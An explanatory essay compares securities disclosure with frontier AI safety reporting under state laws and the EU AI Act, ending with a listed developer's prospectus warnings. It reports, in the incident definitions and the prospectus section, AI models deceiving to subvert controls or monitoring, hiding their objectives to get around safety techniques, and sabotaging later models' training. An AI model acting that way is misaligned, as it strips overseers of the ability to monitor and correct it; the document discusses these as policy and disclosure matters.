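# Differences between securities disclosure and frontier AI safety reporting

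## What securities disclosure and AI safety reporting each require

Securities disclosure law requires companies that sell shares or bonds to the public to publish information about themselves. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 governs new offerings, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs regular reporting afterwards and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee both. Frontier AI safety reporting requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to describe the severe risks their models may pose and the measures they take against them. The European Union's duties began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases its own in over 2027 and 2028.

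Both systems rely mainly on documents rather than approval. The SEC does not decide whether a share is a sound investment, and California's law does not require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model. The documents differ in who writes them, what rules they follow and who they are written for.

### An annual report, from the books to the investor

An annual report starts with the company's ledger, its record of sales, purchases, wages and loans. Suppose a software company collects $24 million in December for a two-year subscription that starts on 1 January. Even though it has been paid, the company has delivered nothing yet, so it can't count any of the $24 million as that year's revenue. Instead, it records an obligation to the customer and moves $1 million a month into revenue as it provides the service. Another company with the same contract has to account for it the same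 way.

That rule belongs to US GAAP, the American accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognises, writes them. Well over a hundred other jurisdictions use IFRS, the international rules written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The two sets of rules treat the subscription the same way, but they differ on other matters. For example, US GAAP lets a company calculate its costs as though it always sold its newest stock first, and IFRS forbids this. The same company can therefore report a different profit under each set of rules. A reconciliation is a statement showing how figures prepared under one set of rules would change under the other.

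Management prepares the financial statements from the ledger. It adds written sections on the business, its results, its lawsuits and the risks it faces. Together these make up the Form 10-K, the SEC's annual report form for American companies. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a certification.

An outside accounting firm then tests the financial statements against evidence such as contracts, bank confirmations and inventory counts. The firm must register with the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The firm usually concludes that the statements present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under US GAAP. This opinion is a form of assurance, which is an independent party's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, about whether a report can be relied on. The opinion covers the financial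 statements and, at larger companies, the internal controls behind them, but not the chapter on risks.

The company files the report on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, where anyone can read it for free. The deadline has long been 60 to 90 days after the end of the financial year, depending on the company's size. Machine-readable tags on the figures let an analyst's software extract revenue from thousands of reports at once. SEC staff review each listed company's filings at least once every three years and may send questions, but they do not vouch for the contents. Investors compare the figures with last year's, or a competitor's, and decide whether to buy, sell or hold.

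### Materiality and antifraud liability

Securities law limits what companies must report through materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The Supreme Court gave the test its modern form in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), holding that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, or, in the court's other wording, that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

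In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had publicly denied merger talks while it was holding them, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude for the company. For a company worth $10 billion, a 2% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, while a 60% chance of losing $20 million is an expected loss of $12 million, so the less likely event weighs more. The multiplication is only an illustration, since the court described a balancing of the two factors and set no figure above which a risk becomes material. Magnitude is measured by the effect on the company and its investors, so harm to outsiders counts only through its effects on the business, such as lawsuits or lost customers.

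Antifraud liability is legal responsibility for false or misleading statements in any form. The main American provision, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths that mislead by omitting a material fact, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The rule applies to remarks on a call with analysts as well as to a Form 10-K.

The rule can reach safety documents that nobody wrote for investors, as a case about driverless cars shows. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe the suit that shareholders brought against General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise in December 2023, after a Cruise vehicle struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise had publicly suggested that the vehicle stopped on impact, but it had to report to regulators what actually happened, and the court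 compared that record with the public statements. The court allowed a claim over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines the term and so supplied a benchmark, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let key claims proceed in March 2025, ruling on what the shareholders had alleged and not on whether anyone had committed fraud. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, expect the documents that the new AI laws require to serve as benchmarks in the same way.

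### "Trust but verify"

Much of the design of the American AI laws comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. The report takes no position on any particular bill, but proposes eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems according to clear standards, and independent mechanisms would check their safety claims. These measures would include whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events.

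Bommasani and colleagues argue for disclosure on the grounds that the AI industry had not settled on norms of transparency and the science of evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do) was immature. They conclude that policy should generate evidence that later policy can use. Annual reports, by contrast, rely on accounting methods that were well established before most of today's companies existed.

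California's legislature copied the report's fourth principle word for word into the findings that open the new law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

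### The documents that three American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the model for laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois' SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeat most of its wording. New York's governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

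All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

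The first document is the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". It explains how a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, including the protection of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. Another is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must describe how it defines and assesses them. New York's version requires this description to be "in detail". The developer must follow its own framework, review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

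Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, whereas public companies file a Form 10-K every year. Every frontier developer must include details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement and any other steps that the framework required. A system card, the technical document that developers already tended to publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

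The developer may redact these two public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers must produce a transparency report only when they release a model to outsiders, so the report does not cover powerful models that a company uses only internally. For internal use, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer sets in California but the authority must agree to in New York and Illinois. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services (the state's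 regulator of banks and insurers), and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They are exempt from state freedom-of-information laws.

The same authorities receive the incident reports, and in Illinois the attorney general receives them too. A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
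- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only item on the list that needs no injury or damage, so a theft of weights that hurts nobody falls outside the definition. A report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description and, on the states' reporting forms, whether internal use was involved. Deadlines differ between the states. The public gets anonymised, aggregated accounts rather than the individual reports. These are due from 1 January 2027 in California, 1 January 2028 in New York and 1 January 2029 in Illinois.

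New York and Illinois also require a short disclosure statement covering the developer's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed developer must list only those with 50% or more. The statutes give no reason for the difference, but SEC rules already require most holders of more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stakes publicly. Illinois also requires an annual report from an independent auditor.

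Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the Illinois act's effective date, but the act delays the framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the act. During 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require them to have. This will make little practical difference because California already requires a framework.

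Each state law also has a small antifraud rule. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, and a large frontier developer also may not make one about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The quoted phrase is familiar from securities law, but none of the three statutes defines "material" or specifies which reasonable person's judgment a court should use to assess it. Under these laws, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, so a collapse in a developer's share price cannot by itself be a catastrophe.

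### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. All providers of general-purpose AI models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* puts the threshold for presuming such risk at 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

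Under the European Union's *Article 55*, providers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

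The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, not Article 55 itself, describes what a safety framework and a model report should look like. The code is voluntary, and providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report, and gives both to the AI Office. It publishes summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Information that the authorities obtain under Article 55 is subject to the act's confidentiality rules. European officials may therefore read much that the public does not, whereas the American states require developers to publish the framework and the transparency report on their own websites.

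| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Public? | Duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, Form 10-K (US) | Company management; an outside auditor adds an opinion | Investors, analysts, SEC staff | Yes | Long in force, under the act of 1934 |
| Safety framework (three states) | Large frontier developers | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | California 1 Jan 2026; New York 1 Jan 2027; Illinois 1 Jan 2028 |
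| Transparency report (three states) | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Anyone | Yes, with redactions | California 1 Jan 2026; New York and Illinois 1 Jan 2027 |
| Confidential risk summary (three states) | Large frontier developers | The designated state office or agency | No | California 1 Jan 2026; New York and Illinois 1 Jan 2027 |
| Incident report (three states) | All frontier developers | The same authorities; in Illinois also the attorney general | No; anonymised totals only | California 1 Jan 2026; New York and Illinois 1 Jan 2027 |
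| Framework and Model Report (EU Code) | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Underlying duties 2 Aug 2025 |
| Serious incident report (EU) | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No | 2 Aug 2025 |
| Summary of training content (EU) | All providers of general-purpose models | Anyone | Yes | 2 Aug 2025 |

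### One report for several authorities

By 2028, a large developer that operates in all four jurisdictions will owe overlapping documents to each of them. Securities law appears to offer a way to avoid this duplication. Since 1991 the United States has accepted certain Canadian companies' prospectuses (the documents that describe a new offering to investors) in the form Canadian rules prescribe, and since 2007 it has accepted foreign companies' accounts under IFRS without a reconciliation to US GAAP. The argument is that if the SEC can rely on another country's documents, California or the AI Office could rely on a safety report written for another jurisdiction.

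When two jurisdictions each accept compliance with the other's rules in place of their own, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. Some people working on AI policy already want something similar. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation across jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers. One Illinois bill, worded quite differently from SB 315, would let a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol satisfy the state's requirement by agreeing to be bound by the EU's rules.

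Five parts of the securities disclosure system help make a report usable by people who did not write it: users who act on the information, a common standard, independent audit, figures that an outsider can check, and enforcement. Whether the analogy with AI safety reporting holds depends on these parts.

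## Who acts on the information: investors, regulators and the public

Investors use a company's disclosures to decide what its shares are worth, and their decisions cost or earn the company money, so managers have a reason to care about what the next report will contain. People also read a frontier AI developer's safety reports, but most of those a catastrophe would hurt own no shares in the developer and cannot punish it by selling.

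### From a filing to a manager's decision

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $500 million a year for its shareholders indefinitely, and they require a return of 10% a year. The company is then worth $5 billion, or $50 for each of its 100 million shares. In its next report, the company discloses that it has lost a large customer, and analysts cut their forecasts to $450 million a year. At $50, the shares now return only 9%, so investors sell until the price falls to $45.

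At the lower price, the company must sell 10 million new shares instead of 9 million to raise $450 million for a new data centre, which leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the business. A chief executive who holds 200,000 shares is $1 million poorer. Managers who expect this have a reason to look after the customer.

A disclosure can also change the company's cost of capital, which is the return that investors require. If the report made the business look riskier and investors began to require 12.5%, the same $500 million a year would be worth $4 billion, or $40 a share, and a project that returns 11% would no longer be worthwhile.

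Most shareholders never read the filing, and the price moves anyway. Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, explained this by describing four ways in which information gets into prices:

- universally informed trading, when every trader knows a fact and so every trade reflects it;
- professionally informed trading, when a fact is public but only specialists study it, and their trades move the price almost as quickly;
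- derivatively informed trading, when a few insiders know a fact and others gradually infer it from unusual prices or volumes;
- uninformed trading, when nobody knows a fact and the price slowly and imperfectly combines many people's guesses.

When information costs less, more traders have it and prices adjust to it faster. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Mechanisms of Derivatives Market Efficiency* divides this cost into the costs of acquiring, processing and verifying the information. Free filings, common accounting rules and audits reduce all three for an annual report. A safety report is also free, but a trader who reads it has to work out what a biology test implies about the chance of a disaster, and usually cannot repeat the test.

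In a retrospective twenty years later, Gilson and Kraakman were more sceptical about how well prices work. Correcting an inflated price usually requires short selling, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Only about 43% of mutual funds had permission to do this, and about 2.5% of registered investment companies did so in the six months to April 2003. Borrowing shares also costs more when investors disagree about a company, so errors last longest where they disagree most, as they may well do about frontier AI developers. Still, managers will respond to prices as long as bad news tends to lower them, even if the size of the drop is sometimes wrong.

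### The harm that shareholders do not bear

The larger difficulty remains even if prices are perfectly accurate. In an example with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, a developer is worth $1.1 trillion. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that one of its models causes a catastrophe costing society $10 trillion, including the developer's own losses. A safeguard costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance.

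The safeguard saves society 0.05% of $10 trillion, or $5 billion a year in expectation, which is $2 billion more than it costs. The developer's shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Even if the catastrophe destroyed the company, the safeguard would save them 0.05% of $1.1 trillion, or $0.55 billion a year, and they would pay $3 billion for it. Better disclosure would not persuade them to accept the safeguard, because the example already assumes that they know every number exactly.

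Lawsuits would not close the gap either. The $0.55 billion already assumes that shareholders lose everything they invested, and limited liability protects the rest of their property even if a court orders the developer to compensate every victim. Investors might value a dollar more highly in a catastrophe, when they would have less money, but they would have to value it about five and a half times as highly before the safeguard paid for itself.

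Investor pressure can work in some cases. By the same arithmetic, shareholders would gain from any measure that halved the risk for less than $0.55 billion a year. They also have strong reasons to prevent frequent, smaller failures, such as outages and leaks of customer data, because much of the cost comes out of the developer's own revenue.

In January 2026, Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticised SB 53 for relying on the theory that investors and customers will leave developers whose disclosures look bad. It cites the failure of financial disclosure to prevent the 2008 crash and of nutrition labels to end obesity. These examples are weak evidence, because nobody knows how much worse things would have been without the disclosures. A better reason to doubt the theory is that shareholders bear only part of society's losses, which would be true even if every investor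 read and understood the disclosures.

### Shareholders who own the rest of the economy

One reply is that many shareholders, such as pension funds and index funds, also hold shares in most other large listed companies. A catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would reduce the value of those holdings too, even if the harm did not appear in the developer's accounts.

In the example, the safeguard is worth its $3 billion cost to shareholders as a group once they bear $6 trillion of the $10 trillion loss, because 0.05% of $6 trillion is $3 billion. The developer accounts for at most $1.1 trillion, so shareholders' other holdings would have to bear at least $4.9 trillion of the remaining $8.9 trillion. If other listed companies lost $4 trillion, the safeguard would cost diversified shareholders more than it saved them.

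| Who decides (all figures invented) | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10 trillion | $5 billion | $3 billion | +$2 billion |
| Shareholders, counting the developer only | $1.1 trillion | $0.55 billion | $3 billion | −$2.45 billion |
| Diversified shareholders who lose $4 trillion elsewhere | $5.1 trillion | $2.55 billion | $3 billion | −$0.45 billion |

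Whether real shareholders would bear enough of the loss depends on the catastrophe. An attack that shut down banks and power grids would lower share prices directly. An epidemic might do most of its harm by killing people, and share prices reflect deaths only to the extent that those deaths affect profits.

Even where a safeguard would benefit diversified shareholders overall, the developer's share price would discourage its managers from adopting it. The safeguard reduces the developer's profits, while most of the benefit goes to airlines, banks and everyone else, so news of it would lower the share price and the value of the managers' own shares. Diversified owners would have to use their votes or talk to the board to get the safeguard adopted, and founders with large stakes might outvote them. A fund that ran such a campaign would also pay for all of it but share the benefits with every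 other fund.

The capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of investors' required returns, does not solve this problem. As Gilson and Kraakman explain, investors can remove risks peculiar to one company by holding many companies, so under the model only risks that affect all assets at once raise the required return. A global AI catastrophe is such a risk. But the model measures how far a company's shares move with the market, regardless of who caused the movement. An airline whose shares would fall as far as the developer's in a catastrophe would face the same increase in its cost of capital.

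Investors' values could have a larger effect. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) discusses research showing that some investors require higher returns from companies whose activities they dislike, regardless of the effect on profits. In the example, the safeguard would leave the developer's shareholders worse off by $2.45 billion a year on balance, only about 0.2% of the company's value. If investors demanded roughly 0.2 percentage points more return a year from a developer without the safeguard, adopting it would pay. This would require enough investors to share the preference, since others could otherwise buy the cheaper shares, and those investors would need to know which developers had the safeguard.

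### Mine-safety records in financial reports

American mining offers a test of whether investors can protect people who own no shares. In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring SEC-registered companies that own American mines to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had published the same records on its website since 2000, so the rule changed where the information appeared and who was likely to see it.

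Christensen and colleagues identified 151 companies subject to the rule and compared their mines with mines whose owners had not registered with the SEC. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much each group changed after the rule and subtracted one change from the other, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all mines equally. The data on safety violations covered 2,726 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second, from 2002 to 2013.

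Citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at mines covered by the reporting rule, relative to other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. The injury figure matters because citations could also have fallen if inspectors had become more reluctant to cite companies that would have to tell their investors. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which added labour costs equal to about 0.9% of revenue. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered all mines, which makes it less likely that the Upper Big Branch disaster, rather than the reporting rule, caused the difference.

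An American company must file a notice with the SEC within four business days when inspectors find an imminent danger. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when companies filed these notices, or $41 million for a company worth $10 billion. The median fall was 0.20%. Mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such filings, and funds that advertised socially responsible investment reduced them most. Investors reacted more strongly to orders that companies filed with the SEC than to those published only on MSHA's website. Christensen and colleagues treat investor pressure as one possible mechanism. Managers may also have felt ashamed, or paid more attention because they had to certify reports containing their safety records.

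This is good evidence that disclosure to investors can help outsiders, since injuries fall mainly on miners and mines still became safer. Because of this externality, shareholders have some reason to pay for safety, but too little. Mine owners also face fines and closures, and the improvement cost them about 1% of revenue. Investor pressure might likewise persuade an AI developer to adopt a cheap safeguard but not an expensive one.

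The mining rule also drew on government inspection records. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and issued citations under a single law, so investors could compare one owner's record with another's. Companies had to report serious citations even when the amounts were too small to be material to investors. No agency inspects frontier models in this way, and the American states keep individual AI incident reports confidential. Putting a developer's own description of its safeguards in a securities filing, such as Anthropic's prospectus, would bring it to more investors but would not give them a record they could compare across developers.

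### Customers and restaurant hygiene grades

Disclosure can also work through customers. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil used the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows as a model of what they call "targeted transparency". According to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019), the grades qualified because they are simple and relevant when diners are choosing a restaurant. A system like this also requires that diners care about what the grade measures and have another restaurant to go to. The restaurant must notice that it is losing customers, and cleaning the kitchen must cost less than losing them.

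Safety reports meet few of these conditions. They are long and technical, and people choosing a chatbot rarely see them. These people also gain less by avoiding an unsafe developer than diners gain by avoiding a dirty restaurant, because they remain exposed to any catastrophe the developer causes. Businesses that build products on a model have more reason to read the report, at least where a failure would disrupt their own work.

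Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results to tax records for 13,544 restaurants and examined hospital admissions across California. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading, and the illness result came up in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues found.

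Ho and colleagues disputed the illness result. They extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than hospital admissions. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the years before grading, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs. The outbreak was already subsiding when grading began. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella cases fell from 20.0 to 16.1 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County. In neighbouring Orange County, which introduced no grades, they fell further, from 20.3 to 12.0.

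Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as though they had introduced grades when Los Angeles did. The model estimated effects about as large as in Los Angeles. It also assumed that foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they moved in opposite directions. Once Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect of the grades disappeared.

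In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They found that illness in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, because a spillover would also have to explain why cases fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles County.

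Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still evidence that the grades influenced customers. The way officials present a grade matters too. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. But better scores do not always mean cleaner kitchens. Earlier research by Ho, described by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

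AI developers could improve their published test results in the same way without making a catastrophe less likely. Finding out whether this had happened would be much harder than it was for restaurants. Although foodborne illness sends people to hospital every week, researchers took nearly 15 years to re-examine the Los Angeles result. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions varied too much to detect even a 20% effect reliably. Catastrophes that kill more than 50 people are far rarer than food poisoning, so researchers will have to judge safety reports by lesser events, such as near misses and failed safeguards, without knowing exactly how these relate to the risk of catastrophe.

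### What officials and experts can do

Governments can act for people who own no shares and buy nothing from the developer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to government, to one another and to independent experts. If a report shows that a model has new biological or cyber capabilities, national security officials can call for further evaluations or other measures. Other developers can use the same information to revise their safety frameworks, emergency plans and checks on customers. Outside experts can test developers' claims and advise officials in fields where the government lacks knowledge.

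Responding to an AI safety report demands more than deciding to sell shares. Kolt and colleagues say a government body must keep the information secure, understand it, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. An investor who misreads a company's disclosure usually loses some money, and other traders may correct the price. If only one agency receives a safety report and misreads it, there may be nobody else to notice the mistake.

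Legal authority is the weakest of the four under California's SB 53. Officials can penalise a developer for breaking the reporting rules or its own framework. But as Stanford Law School points out, the law does not define an adequate risk assessment or prohibit the release of a model that fails the developer's tests. If the developer has promised in its framework to withhold such a model, releasing it breaks the law. Otherwise, an alarming report gives officials a reason to seek new powers but no immediate power to act.

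Members of the public can also act on safety reports. Journalists and researchers can compare what a developer promised with what it did, voters can press for stricter laws, and shareholders can cite a false statement in a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues expected transparency to inform consumers, the public and future policymakers. Political pressure takes months or years, whereas a share price can respond to a filing the same day.

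### Why some safety information must stay secret

Financial information generally becomes more useful to investors as more of them have it, because more people can trade on it and find mistakes in it. The SEC's Regulation FD generally requires an American company that gives material information to analysts or large investors to make it public. Publishing accounts can also help competitors, but a revenue figure does not help anyone break into the company.

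A safety report may help someone misuse the model it describes or steal its weights. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. To judge how serious the other 1% was, an expert would ask for the requests that succeeded and the model's answers. Publishing them would also show an attacker which wording to use. Similarly, a detailed description of how the developer protects its model weights could help an outsider assess the protection or defeat it.

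Kolt and colleagues propose giving different readers different information. Only governments would receive details of how developers train and use their models, including plans for future training. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, so a company could not learn from its rivals while reporting nothing itself. The general public is not a recipient in any category. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer can also be a commercially valuable way of making it more capable.

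Restricting who can read a safety report protects the information in it but removes the outside scrutiny that financial markets rely on. A short seller can find an error in a company's public accounts and profit from exposing it. An outsider reading a redacted safety report has much less information, and often cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped attackers or embarrassed the company.

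Developers can publish some things at little risk, such as whether they tested a model before release, who ran the tests, how long the tests took and whether the model crossed a capability threshold. They can also publish the details of a weakness after fixing it, as software companies often do. Waiting for a fix does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix the copies other people already have.

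## What listed AI developers tell shareholders about catastrophic risk

A frontier developer that lists its shares must describe the dangers of its models to investors as well as in its safety reports. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long reported to investors, but AI is only part of their business. SpaceX, which makes rockets and satellites and owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and does little else, followed in November.

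*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named two law firms working on OpenAI's listing. OpenAI could already have sent the SEC a confidential draft. Anthropic submitted its own confidential draft on 1 June 2026, almost five months before publishing it.

### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

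An American company files a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus, before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. It has 335 pages, and 93 of them (about 28%) describe "risk factors", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's filing has more than 250 pages, of which 38 (roughly 15%) cover risk.

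The length of a filing's risk section is weak evidence of danger. Investors can more easily sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it described, so lawyers have good reason to add warnings. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Many of the risks Anthropic lists, such as its dependence on a few big customers and on chips made in Taiwan, would apply to any large technology company.

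Anthropic's S-1 includes an unusual warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, weaponize it or let it act with little supervision. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges some of its own staff share this concern.

Anthropic's S-1 also explains how a disaster might happen. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could therefore introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure misalignment. It also says that deciding whether to release a model is a judgement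 call it may get wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

These warnings focus on the company's own prospects. Anthropic tells investors that models may develop too quickly for adequate safeguards, and that this could harm its business through accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation. An accident at another developer could harm it too, by turning the public against the whole industry. Anthropic also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For shareholders, this means a claim could bankrupt the company. Victims would then go uncompensated, but a prospectus does not have to count their losses.

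Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks even these warnings understate the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misalignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

### The share price after the warnings

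Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced eight days earlier, and sold about 980 million shares, according to The Tech Portal. The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors.

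Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. The closing price was 17% above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell by more than 2%.

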